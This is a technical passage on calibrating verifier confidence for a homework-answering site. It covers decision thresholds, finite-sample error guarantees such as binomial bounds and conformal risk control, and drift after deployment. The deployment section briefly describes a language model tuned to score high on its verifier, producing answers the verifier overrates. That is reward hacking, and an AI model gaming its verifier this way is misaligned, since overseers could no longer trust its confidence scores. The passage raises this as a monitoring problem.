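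Even if calibration leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, one benefit is that the site can calculate the threshold directly from the cost, so it can change the cost without refitting anything. The table applies this rule to the four sets of confidences at five costs.

| Cost of a mistake | Threshold | Plain sigmoid | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 474 | 474 | 509 | 509 |
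| 2 | 0.67 | 244 | 244 | 348 | 348 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 180 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 24 | 0.96 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A calibration error in either direction loses points only when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. At c = 24, the site still shows the best group under the plain sigmoid, which assigns 0.98 confidence to answers that are right 94% of the time, and it loses 100 points. At c = 9, the site declines every question under temperature scaling, because the confidence never exceeds 0.86. Platt scaling gives the best cut-off in every row except c = 4, where the threshold falls between its confidence of 0.70 at energy 0 and the true accuracy of 0.84.

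If the penalty for a mistake is fixed, a site that keeps its labelled energies can use them to find the best cut-off again, and the probabilities are mostly a convenience. They become more useful when the penalty varies between questions. Suppose the penalty is 9 points with a beginner, who won't notice the mistake, and 2 points with an expert. The system should then give an answer with confidence 0.82 to the expert but not to the beginner.

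Building the penalty for mistakes into a model's training makes it harder to change later. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that language models trained with one fixed penalty can't adapt to users with different risk preferences. Its method trains the model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. The paper describes it as a drawback that ordinary confidence estimates need an external rule, but for the homework site that rule is one line of arithmetic.

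Probabilities also make scores from different subjects comparable. With the isotonic curve and subject offsets fitted earlier, a site using a threshold of 0.80 shows algebra answers with energies up to 0 but geometry answers only at −4. It then earns 260 points instead of 180. Of the 400 answers it shows, 28 (7%) are wrong, compared with 13% at the same coverage using energies alone. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the map now uses the subject as well as the score and so can reorder answers. Similarly, if two verifiers share the work, the site can apply one threshold to their calibrated confidences instead of a separate energy cut-off for each.

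### How far a ranking is from perfect

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how much accuracy a system could gain by ranking its answers better. They compare the system with a perfect ranking, which puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. If a share a of all answers is correct, the perfect ranking's accuracy is 1 up to coverage a and a/k at any larger coverage k. The selective-classification gap is the perfect ranking's accuracy minus the real system's accuracy at the same coverage.

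In the running example, a is 0.64. At 60% coverage, a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy and the energy ranking gives 86%, a gap of 0.14. At 80% coverage, a perfect ranking would give 0.64/0.80 = 80% and the energy ranking gives 76%, a gap of 0.04. A strictly increasing map doesn't move the curve, so it can't narrow the gap at any coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five causes:

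- noise, where the input doesn't settle what the right answer is;
- a limited model, which makes mistakes that the best possible model would avoid;
- ranking errors, where confidence doesn't follow the true chance of being correct;
- sampling error from a finite test set;
- other practical problems, mainly imperfect training and test data that differ from the training data.

They also state a theorem that the gap is at most the sum of five corresponding terms, but the theorem is false as printed. Suppose the right answer to a set of yes-or-no questions is "yes" 10% of the time, regardless of the input, and a classifier always says "yes". At 10% coverage the perfect ranking has accuracy 1 and the classifier has accuracy 0.1, so the gap is 0.9. With a very large test set, the printed formulas give 0.1 for noise and 0 for both the model's limits and its ranking. The error is in the formula for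 the model's limits, which should measure the accuracy lost compared with the best possible classifier. With that correction the bound holds, but the terms for noise and the model's limits then add up to the whole selective risk, so the bound holds however good or bad the ranking is. The five causes are therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as a way to divide up the gap. The result about increasing maps is unaffected, since it needs only the proof above.

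### Experiments with temperature scaling

The experiments compare four confidence scores on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The baseline is the softmax probability of the top class, and the second is the same probability after temperature scaling. The third comes from self-adaptive training, which retrains the network while gradually replacing doubtful labels with its own predictions. The fourth comes from a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five networks trained from different starting points. Rabanser's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, includes the same work and gives these figures, where the gap is averaged over all levels of coverage.

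| Score | Small network, gap | ECE | ResNet-18, gap | ECE | WideResNet-50, gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

The pattern is clearest in the small network. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of its calibration error but did not change the gap. Self-adaptive training produced a badly calibrated network with a slightly smaller gap, and the ensemble cut the gap by about a quarter. Retraining also changes which images a network classifies correctly, so better ranking may not explain all of the reduction.

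A smaller test used Gemma 3, an open language model, on two multiple-choice exams. Rabanser and Papernot report that temperature scaling again lowered ECE without narrowing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both. The gap depended much more on the questions. On MMLU, the 4-billion-parameter model's gap was 0.107 overall, but 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The 12-billion-parameter model's overall gap was 0.082.

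They also describe a way to check whether the ranking has room to improve, which is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes and see whether its squared error is lower than that of the first model's own confidence. On CIFAR-100, such a predictor clearly beat the plain and temperature-scaled probabilities but had almost no advantage over the ensemble. The homework site could run this check with a small model that takes the energy, subject and answer length as inputs. If that model can't beat the calibrated confidence on held-out questions, those inputs add little.

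### Earlier findings that seemed to conflict

Earlier studies disagreed on whether calibration improves abstention or makes it worse. Most of the disagreement goes away once the methods are separated by whether they can reorder answers.

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that some methods that improve calibration during training make confidence scores worse at separating correct from incorrect classifications. For a ResNet110 network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for this task was 0.908 with ordinary training, 0.869 with mixup, which trains on blends of two images, and 0.819 with label smoothing, which trains on softened labels. These methods produce a new network with new scores, so the proof about increasing maps doesn't apply and the ranking can get worse. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports similar harm on ImageNet,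 a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes. Zhu and colleagues also found that temperature scaling, applied after training, did not help.

Rabanser and Papernot cite Galil and colleagues (2023), who studied 523 ImageNet classifiers, for the finding that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction. This is possible because temperature scaling can reorder examples when there are many classes. Once the confidences of two images cross, the pair stays swapped until they cross again. Rabanser and Papernot are therefore wrong to infer that swaps are rare from the fact that crossings occur only at isolated temperatures. Their table is better evidence that the effect is small, since temperature scaling changed the gap by at most 0.001. Temperature scaling can't improve selective prediction for a verifier with a single score, because it can't reorder the examples.

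Calibration maps that create ties are another source of mixed results. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning gave the best calibration overall but lowered AUROC in most cases, because every answer in a bin gets the same confidence. Isotonic regression had the best AUROC of the methods compared. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for selective classification because it creates these ties.

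*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) finds that rejecting low-confidence predictions from MedFuse, a model that predicts 25 clinical conditions, helps less, or even does harm, for conditions where the model is badly calibrated on patients who have the condition. This correlation across conditions doesn't show that poor calibration is the cause, because a condition that is rare and hard to predict could easily cause both problems. Calibration can also have a direct effect in this kind of task if confidence means distance from 0.5. For example, if the model gives one patient a 30% chance of having a condition and another a 65% chance, it is more confident in its "no" (70%) than in its "yes" (65%). Adding 0.5 to both log-odds changes the chances to 41% and 75%, which makes the "yes" more confident than the "no". The homework site doesn't have this problem, because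 it only ever shows an answer as correct or declines.

### A study of gated automation

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured how much work a system can automate when it acts on confident answers and sends the rest to a person. They tested Gemma 2, an open language model with 2 billion parameters, on 10,705 questions. Nearly all came from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and 164 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. An automatic grader marked 81% of the answers correct.

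Their own method is a confidence head, a logistic regression on the 2,304 numbers in the language model's last hidden state. They trained it on about 75,000 graded answers and left the language model unchanged. For closed models, they trained "metamodels" that see only the text of the passage, question and answer. The comparison also included four scores with no training on these labels:

- the average probability of the answer's tokens;
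- Laya, a typed-decision model, which returns a probability for a yes-or-no question without generating text;
- a separate call that asks Gemma to judge the answer;
- a confidence that Gemma states along with its answer.

The table shows each score's AUROC, its ECE before and after Platt scaling, and the share of answers it could automate at three accuracy targets. The metamodel shown is the random forest, which automated more answers at the 95% target than the other two metamodels.

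| Score | AUROC | ECE, before and after | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.88 | 0.22 → 0.006 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Metamodel | 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 → 0.01 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Typed-decision model | 0.74 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemma as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
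| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 → 0.009 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Someone choosing by raw ECE would have picked one of the bottom three rows. The head's ECE was three times as high, but at the 95% target it automated 62.1% of the answers, while the typed-decision model automated 0.2%. Platt scaling reduced the head's ECE to 0.006 and left its AUROC at 0.88. The head's Brier score fell from 0.16, no better than always predicting the base rate, to 0.09, the best of any method. The typed-decision model's score stayed at 0.13 because it had little calibration error to remove and its resolution was less than half the head's (0.029 compared with 0.064).

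The head's raw confidences were too low, partly because its training gave correct answers less weight. A raw threshold of only 0.53 reached 95% accuracy. Platt scaling would change the threshold's value without changing which answers pass it.

The two prompted scores failed for a simpler reason. A threshold can't pick out the best 20% of answers if nearly all of them are tied. Across all 10,705 answers, the judge's score took 13 different values and the stated confidence took 8, and for each, most answers had the same value.

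AUROC was a better guide than ECE, but all three metamodels had an AUROC of 0.80 and still automated very different shares of the answers at the 95% target, from 9.0% to 22.7%. The share automated at a strict target depends on how many mistakes are among the highest-scoring answers, whereas AUROC averages over the whole ranking.

Good ranking also means that reviewers spend less of their time confirming correct answers. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers sent for review were wrong with the head and 24% with the random forest, compared with 19% of all answers.

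#### Checks and limits

Alves and Vermeersch chose the thresholds in the table on the same answers they used to measure coverage, which can make the results too optimistic. They repeated the test by choosing each threshold on nine tenths of the answers and applying it to the remaining tenth. At the 95% target, the head's coverage went from 62.1% to 61.9%, and its automated answers still met the target. The typed-decision model's coverage went from 0.2% to 2.1%. Its original figure amounts to about 20 answers, so the exact ratio between the two methods is unreliable, but the head still covers far more answers. A linear metamodel with a threshold set for 97% accuracy reached 94.2% on held-out answers, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended rate.

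The comparison favours the head in some ways. The head learned from tens of thousands of labels for this task, while the typed-decision model had no training on it. The judge was the same 2-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, and a stronger judge might do much better. On the 164 TruthfulQA answers, the judge had a slightly higher AUROC than the head (0.66 against 0.62), although that sample is too small to rank them. The study also left out methods that compare several sampled answers. Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study, and they have not released their code.

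These limits weaken the case for this head more than the general point about calibration, which follows from the proof. The table shows how large the effect can be in practice.

#### Results on unseen datasets

Alves and Vermeersch then applied the same scores, without retraining, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, including biomedical questions and school textbooks. Gemma answered 65% of these correctly. The head still ranked answers best on all six datasets, with an AUROC of 0.83 on the pooled answers. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%.

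They say their data can't separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of changed scores. A rule in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) allows a rough separation. When a system accepts only some answers, the odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the original odds times the ratio of the share of correct answers accepted to the share of wrong answers accepted. On the original questions, the head accepted 76.1% of correct answers and 17.9% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 4.3. Since 81% of all answers were correct, the odds rise from 4.3 to about 18, which means about 95% of accepted answers are correct. If the ratio had stayed the same on the new questions, the odds would have risen from 1.9 to about 8, or 89% correct. The observed figure was 88%, so the lower base rate of correct answers explains nearly all of the drop at this threshold.

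The same rule explains why a strict target becomes much harder to meet. An accuracy of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Reaching those odds requires a ratio of about 4.5 on the original questions but about 10 on the new ones, so the head has to reject many more answers. Even with a new threshold chosen on the new answers, the head automated only 20.7% of them at the 95% target, and no other method automated more than 0.4%.

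Results also differ widely between datasets, which the overall figures don't show. With the threshold at 0.5, the head accepted 94% of the correct answers on one dataset of short factual questions but only 21% on the textbook questions. A homework site that added a new subject could likewise end up declining most of the correct answers at its existing threshold, and it would need labels from that subject to detect the problem.

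## Setting a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target

A site's operators may know what error rate they can tolerate even if they can't quantify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, where it is hard to quantify the harm of handing control back to the driver. Suppose a school will use the homework site only if at most 15% of the answers it shows are wrong. The site then needs a cut-off on the energy that keeps selective risk at or below 15% and coverage as high as possible.

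In the running data, showing every answer with an energy of 0 or lower gives 84 errors in 600 answers, an error rate of 14%. The next cut-off raises the rate to 24%. Based on these figures, the site would pick 0 and answer 60% of questions.

### Why the observed error rate is not enough

The 14% is an estimate from a sample. If the true selective risk at this cut-off were 15%, there would still be a 27% chance of seeing 84 or fewer errors in a sample of 600. A cut-off with a true risk just above the target would look acceptable in almost half of all calibration sets.

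Searching through many cut-offs makes this worse, because the site may keep one that met the target by chance. A cut-off that shows 200 answers and has a true risk of 18% has a 16% chance of meeting the 15% target on the calibration set. With twenty such cut-offs, each showing different answers, the chance that at least one meets the target is 97%. Real cut-offs share most of their answers, so the effect is smaller but still large. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated a system that takes the loosest cut-off meeting a 5% target on 200 calibration examples. It exceeded the target on new data in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on the base rate. With real detectors of faulty machine sounds and AI-generated images, the same rule missed its targets in 20% to 68% of random splits.

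### Testing cut-offs from strictest to loosest

A safer method compares the target with an upper bound on the true error rate. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, explain why the binomial distribution gives this bound. If the site fixes a cut-off in advance and the questions are independent, each shown answer is wrong with the same probability r, the selective risk. The number of errors among n shown answers is therefore binomial. After k errors, the 95% upper bound is the value of r that solves

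Σ C(n, j) r^j (1 − r)^(n−j) = 0.05, with j running from 0 to k.

Any larger r would produce k or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) combines the bound with a search that stops early:

1. List the cut-offs from strictest to loosest before looking at the labels.
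2. Compute the upper bound at the strictest cut-off.
3. If the bound is at or below the target, move to the next cut-off. Otherwise stop.
4. Use the last cut-off that passed. If none passed, show nothing.

| Highest energy shown | Errors | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Most errors that would pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12 of 200 | 6% | 9.5% | 21 | Passes |
| −2 | 52 of 400 | 13% | 16.1% | 47 | Fails, so the search stops |
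| 0 | 84 of 600 | 14% | 16.5% | 75 | Not tested |

All three observed rates are below 15%, but only the first cut-off passes. The coverage that the site can guarantee is 20%, not 60%.

The true risk at −2 may still be below 15%, but 400 shown answers are too few to rule out a higher one. If the observed rate stayed at 13%, the site would need about 900 shown answers to pass, and so would have to label about 2,300 questions. With an observed rate of 14% at energy 0, it would need about 3,500 shown answers and nearly 6,000 labelled questions.

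#### Why stopping at the first failure works

The search runs several tests at the 5% level, yet its overall chance of choosing an unsafe cut-off is still at most 5%. It can choose an unsafe cut-off only if the first one on the list with a true risk above 15% passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%. This holds even if risk doesn't rise steadily as the cut-off loosens, provided the order of the cut-offs is fixed in advance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) stresses this requirement in its more general version of the method.

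A site that tests every cut-off and keeps the loosest one that passes loses this protection, because each unsafe cut-off has a separate chance of passing. The confidence-bound baseline in *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of cut-offs, so with five cut-offs each test runs at the 1% level. The bound at energy −4 rises to 11.1%, so the result in this example is the same.

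The correction requires more data when the list is long. Zhou and Wang calculate that with 200 candidate thresholds and 90% confidence, a 10% target requires at least 73 accepted answers without an error, compared with 22 for a single test. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a smaller correction because their binary search tests only about log₂ n thresholds. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, their method with a 1% target accepted 78.6% of test images, with an error rate of 0.92% on those images. However, their proof sketch treats the thresholds as fixed, even though each one depends on the result of the previous test, so the correction may be too small.

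If every answer has a different score, the strictest cut-off might show only one answer. Even if that answer is correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 95%, so early stopping would end the search immediately. The list should start at a cut-off that shows enough answers that it could pass. For a 15% target at 95% confidence, that takes at least 19 answers, and with exactly 19, all must be correct. *Learn then Test* skips thresholds that accept fewer than 25 images. The homework site can use the energies of earlier, unlabelled answers to place its cut-offs.

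#### Only the ranking matters

The procedure doesn't use probabilities from the verifier. The site counts errors on one side of a cut-off, so raw energies work as well as calibrated confidences. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the same point about softmax outputs, which they use only to rank images. A poor ranking reduces coverage but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Zhou and Wang found that for sound detectors with an AUROC of 0.65 or less, where half of the examples were errors, the certified rules abstained on nearly everything at target error rates up to 20%.

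### Conformal risk control and the changing denominator

Conformal risk control makes a promise about the average loss on a new question. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting for which

(n / (n + 1)) · (average loss on n calibration questions) + B / (n + 1)

is at or below the target, where B is the largest possible loss. The second term allows for the worst outcome on the new question. The guarantee requires a monotone loss, meaning that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any question.

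A loss of 1 when the site shows a wrong answer and 0 otherwise meets this condition, since a stricter cut-off can't add wrong answers. On the running data, the formula gives 85/1,001 = 8.5% at an energy cut-off of 0 and 195/1,001 = 19.5% at 2. With a target of 15%, the site would choose the cut-off of 0. But this limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the site declines. A system that answered 150 questions in 1,000 and got all 150 wrong would meet the same target. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that selective risk is hard to control because the number of accepted answers is random, a difficulty that ordinary conformal risk control avoids.

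To control selective risk, the error rate among shown answers, the loss must also account for correct answers. With a 15% target, a suitable loss is 0.85 for a wrong answer shown, −0.15 for a correct answer shown and 0 for a declined question. Its average is at or below zero exactly when selective risk is at or below 15%. This loss isn't monotone, because a stricter cut-off lowers it from 0.85 to 0 when it removes a wrong answer but raises it from −0.15 to 0 when it removes a correct one.

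*Conformal Risk Control* proves with an example that, without monotonicity, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The paper's general fix replaces each question's loss with the highest loss it would have at that cut-off or any stricter one. Here that would be 0 for every correct answer, so the average could never fall below zero, and the correction term would make every cut-off fail.

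#### Attempts to keep a finite-sample guarantee

Wang and colleagues' LEC uses this loss and takes the loosest cut-off at which the losses of the shown answers add up to −1 or less. They incorrectly claim a guarantee for calibration sets of any size. If half of the answers at every score are wrong, every cut-off has a selective risk of 50%. But in some calibration sets the seven best-scoring answers will all be correct, which brings the total to −1.05 and lets the system start answering. The proof treats the cut-off as fixed, although it is fitted to the calibration answers and not to the new one.

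Two other papers allow the average loss to exceed the target somewhat and try to measure by how much. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that the excess is at most of order √(log m / n) for m thresholds and n calibration questions, and that this rate can't be improved for the standard rule. With 100 thresholds, their bound on the excess is 0.056 for 1,000 questions and 0.018 for 10,000.

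*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) instead measures how much the loss changes when one calibration example is left out of the fit. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 calibration images, the estimated excess over the target error rate was only 0.006. This estimate comes from bootstrap resampling, which has no proven guarantee here. Accuracy among accepted images was slightly below the 90% target without a correction and slightly above it with one, while the high-probability method was much more conservative.

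In both papers, the excess applies to the average over all questions. For selective answering, dividing the excess by coverage gives the extra error rate among shown answers, but Angelopoulos's stated result omits this step. At 40% coverage, an excess of 0.056 becomes 14 percentage points, which is nearly as large as a 15% target and would make that target almost meaningless.

### The August 2026 asymptotic method

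*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) gives up the finite-sample guarantee. It uses the same loss but requires the total to stay below a small negative number at the chosen cut-off and at every stricter one. This prevents the method from choosing a loose cut-off that passes by luck when stricter ones fail. With a 15% target, the total must be about −0.85 or less. On the running data it is −18 at energy −4, −8 at −2, −6 at 0 and 74 at 2. The method would therefore choose 0 and answer 60% of questions, three times as many as the exact binomial test allows.

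The theorem guarantees that the average error rate among accepted answers is at or below the target in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, assuming that coverage doesn't shrink to zero. It gives no guarantee for a calibration set of 1,000 questions.

Lin and Dong tested the method with a 15% target on CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). They used two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 100 random splits. The table averages results over the two models. A "miss" is a split in which the error rate on the test answers exceeded 15%.

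| Method | CoQA, error rate | Accepted | Misses | MedMCQA, error rate | Accepted | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate only | 16.4% | 58.6% | 64% | 16.7% | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| Hoeffding bound | 11.0% | 33.3% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 44.9% | 0% |
| Exact binomial bound | 12.4% | 39.1% | 2.5% | 11.8% | 51.4% | 1.5% |
| LEC | 14.8% | 49.5% | 25.5% | 14.6% | 62.0% | 19% |
| Asymptotic method | 14.3% | 46.2% | 12.5% | 13.8% | 58.7% | 8% |

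The asymptotic method accepted 13 to 14 percentage points more answers than the Hoeffding bound. (The paper's introduction gives smaller gains, which don't match its results table.) The Hoeffding bound is easy to improve on when outcomes are either right or wrong, because it ignores the fact that rare errors vary less from sample to sample. It adds √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) to the observed error rate, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. At energy −4 in the running data, it gives an upper limit of 14.7% on the error rate, compared with 9.5% for the exact bound.

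The asymptotic method gained about 7 points over the exact bound, but its guarantee is weaker and it missed the target error rate more often. With only 100 calibration questions, it missed the target in 26% of CoQA splits and 20% of MedMCQA splits. At a 5% target, it found no usable threshold in 16% of CoQA splits and 22% of MedMCQA splits.

These figures need checking, because the rule as published can't have produced them. When all scores differ, the strictest cut-off shows one answer, whose loss is at best −0.15, above the limit of −0.85. Every looser cut-off then fails too, because the rule requires all stricter cut-offs to pass. The search would have to start from a cut-off that shows at least six answers. An experiment that removes the condition on stricter cut-offs also raises doubt, because the remaining rule is almost identical to LEC but has a reported miss rate of 65% on CoQA,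 compared with 25.5% for LEC.

### What each method promises

| Method | Error rate it controls | Where the promise holds | Calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial tests in a fixed order | Among shown answers | In at least 95% of calibration sets | Any size |
| Conformal risk control | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | On average over calibration sets | Any size |
| Lin and Dong | Among shown answers | On average over calibration sets | Only in the limit |

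A guarantee on the average error rate can hide large differences between calibration sets. If half of all sets led to a 5% error rate and half to 25%, with the same coverage, the average would be 15%. A site that calibrates once and then runs for a year uses only one of those sets, so a high-probability guarantee is more useful to it. An average guarantee makes more sense for a company that recalibrates often or runs many similar systems.

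All of these guarantees depend on new questions resembling the calibration questions. The binomial test assumes that both are drawn independently from the same population, so the calibration set should again contain one returned answer per question. When Zhou and Wang calibrated on some simulated groups and tested on others, the exact bound's miss rate at a 10% target rose from 0% to 27%.

#### Guarantees within subjects

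Even when the error rate across all shown answers meets the target, the rate in one subject can also be much higher. At energy 0, the overall error rate is 14%, but it is 6% in algebra and 22% in geometry. Zhou and Wang found a similar spread in their image detector. With one threshold set for a 20% target, error rates ranged from 0–2% for two image generators to 23–30% for two others.

The site can run the tests separately for each subject, each at the 2.5% level, so that both guarantees hold together with 95% confidence. Algebra passes at the first three cut-offs, with 2 errors in 100 answers, 12 in 200 and 18 in 300, but fails at the fourth, with 58 in 400. Geometry fails at the strictest cut-off, with 10 errors in 100. The site would show 300 algebra answers, raising its coverage from 20% to 30%, but no geometry answers until it had collected more labels or improved its verifier.

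Using one cut-off strict enough for every group reduces coverage much more, from 62% to 2% at a 10% error target in Zhou and Wang's simulation.

### Choosing a guaranteed threshold, a probability or both

A guaranteed threshold suits a site that has committed to a fixed error limit, such as the school's 15%. The site needs labels and a ranking, but it doesn't need to fit a calibration map or quantify how bad mistakes are. The guarantee covers the shown answers as a group but provides little assurance about any one of them.

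A calibrated probability is better than a single threshold when the decision varies from one answer to the next, such as when a mistake harms a beginner more than an expert. But it doesn't guarantee the overall error rate, even if it did well in testing.

The site can have both by fitting the map on half of its labelled questions and testing thresholds on the other half. It needs this split if the map can reorder answers, as the one with subject offsets does, because otherwise the labels used to test the thresholds would also have influenced the ranking.

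Suppose both halves of the running data have the same shares of correct answers. Ranked by confidence with subject offsets, the 500 test questions give these results:

| Lowest confidence shown | Errors | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 of 50 | 9.1% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 9 of 150 | 10.2% | Passes |
| 0.85 | 14 of 200 | 10.7% | Passes |
| 0.70 | 42 of 300 | 17.7% | Fails |

The site can now guarantee an error rate below 15% at 40% coverage, twice the coverage it could guarantee with raw energies, even though it used only half of the labels for the test. The subject offsets made this possible by improving the ranking. The site can also show each student a confidence next to the answer.

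## Keeping the confidence estimates right after deployment

The homework site fitted its map and set its thresholds on answers it labelled before launch. Both stay right only while new answers resemble those. After launch, exam season brings harder questions, the site switches to a newer language model, and its developers tune that model to score higher on the verifier. Each change makes the confidence estimates less accurate in a different way.

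| Change | Ranking | Probabilities | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base rate | Unchanged | All wrong by the same amount in log-odds | More good scores or more bad ones, in a predictable pattern |
| Harder or unfamiliar questions | Usually worse | Usually too high | Worse scores and more declined questions, but accuracy falls further than the scores suggest |
| New language model | Better or worse | Too high or too low | A sudden change on the day of the switch |
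| Language model trained or selected for high scores | Worse, especially among the best scores | Too high, especially at the top | Rising confidence without a matching rise in accuracy |

Confirming any of these requires labelled answers. Scores alone can't show whether average confidence rose because the language model improved or because it learned to produce answers that the verifier overrates.

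### Correcting for a new base rate

Let π be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are

P(correct | s) / P(wrong | s) = [π / (1 − π)] · [P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)].

The last factor is how much more common the score is among correct answers than among wrong ones. If it stays the same while the base rate changes from π to π′, taking logarithms and subtracting gives

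new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π′ / (1 − π′)) − log(π / (1 − π)).

Suppose a verifier was trained on data where half the answers were correct, and is now used where only 20% are. It gives an answer a 0.80 probability of being correct, which is log-odds of log 4 = 1.39. To adjust for the new base rate, add its log-odds, log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and subtract those of the training base rate, log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The new log-odds are 1.39 − 1.39 − 0 = 0, so the adjusted probability that the answer is correct is 0.50.

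The correction assumes that the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers each stay the same. AUROC depends only on these two distributions, so it doesn't change either.

Under the same assumption, the site can estimate the new base rate without labels. In the running data, 81% of correct answers and 23% of wrong ones have an energy of 0 or lower, as do 60% of answers overall. If that overall share falls to 46%, solving 0.81π′ + 0.23(1 − π′) = 0.46 for the new base rate π′ gives about 0.40, down from 0.64. A confidence of 0.82 from the isotonic map should then become 0.63, and 0.94 should become 0.85.

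The other energies provide a rough check. If 40% of answers are correct, about 14% of all answers should have an energy of −4, 17% of −2, 16% of 0, 24% of 2 and 30% of 4. If the logged shares are very different, the assumption is wrong. A close match is weaker evidence that it is right, because harder questions can also make correct answers score worse and produce similar shares.

In a reward-model experiment, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) fitted a Platt map to 1,024 answers, 36% of them correct, and then froze the map. On problems that a small language model mostly failed, the map's average confidence was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. On a broader set, where the model got at least half its attempts right on two thirds of the problems, the map's confidence was slightly too low. Both errors are in the direction a change of base rate predicts.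 However, AUROC was also lower on the hard problems (0.89 compared with 0.956), so correcting for the base rate would probably not have fixed everything.

### Harder or unfamiliar questions

Harder questions usually break the assumption behind the base-rate correction. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems. As problems got harder, the judges accepted a smaller share of the correct answers, while the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites a verifier that rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If a site corrects only for the lower base rate, its confidence will still be too high for accepted answers and too low for rejected ones.

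This is one reason maps fitted on MATH mostly failed on AIME, and the gated-automation study needed new thresholds for new datasets. Balaji found something similar after moving a threshold from GSM8K to other tests. For one small Qwen model, the target error rate was 64%, the same as the model's overall error rate on GSM8K. On two multiple-choice tests, the model got 77% and 79% of all answers wrong, and the answers the threshold accepted were still wrong 75% and 76% of the time. The score had almost stopped separating right answers from wrong ones, so a new map could not have helped much.

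Unfamiliar wording can also cause problems. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model on English texts and summaries, then translated one or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy here is how often the model picked the summary people preferred, and confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability of the model's choice.

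| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Unfamiliar answers did much more harm than unfamiliar prompts. When LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted words at random instead, moderate damage lowered accuracy faster than confidence. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became good again. Answers that look nearly normal may therefore be the most dangerous. These results come from one small reward model from 2023 that judged preferences rather than correctness, so their direction is more useful than their size.

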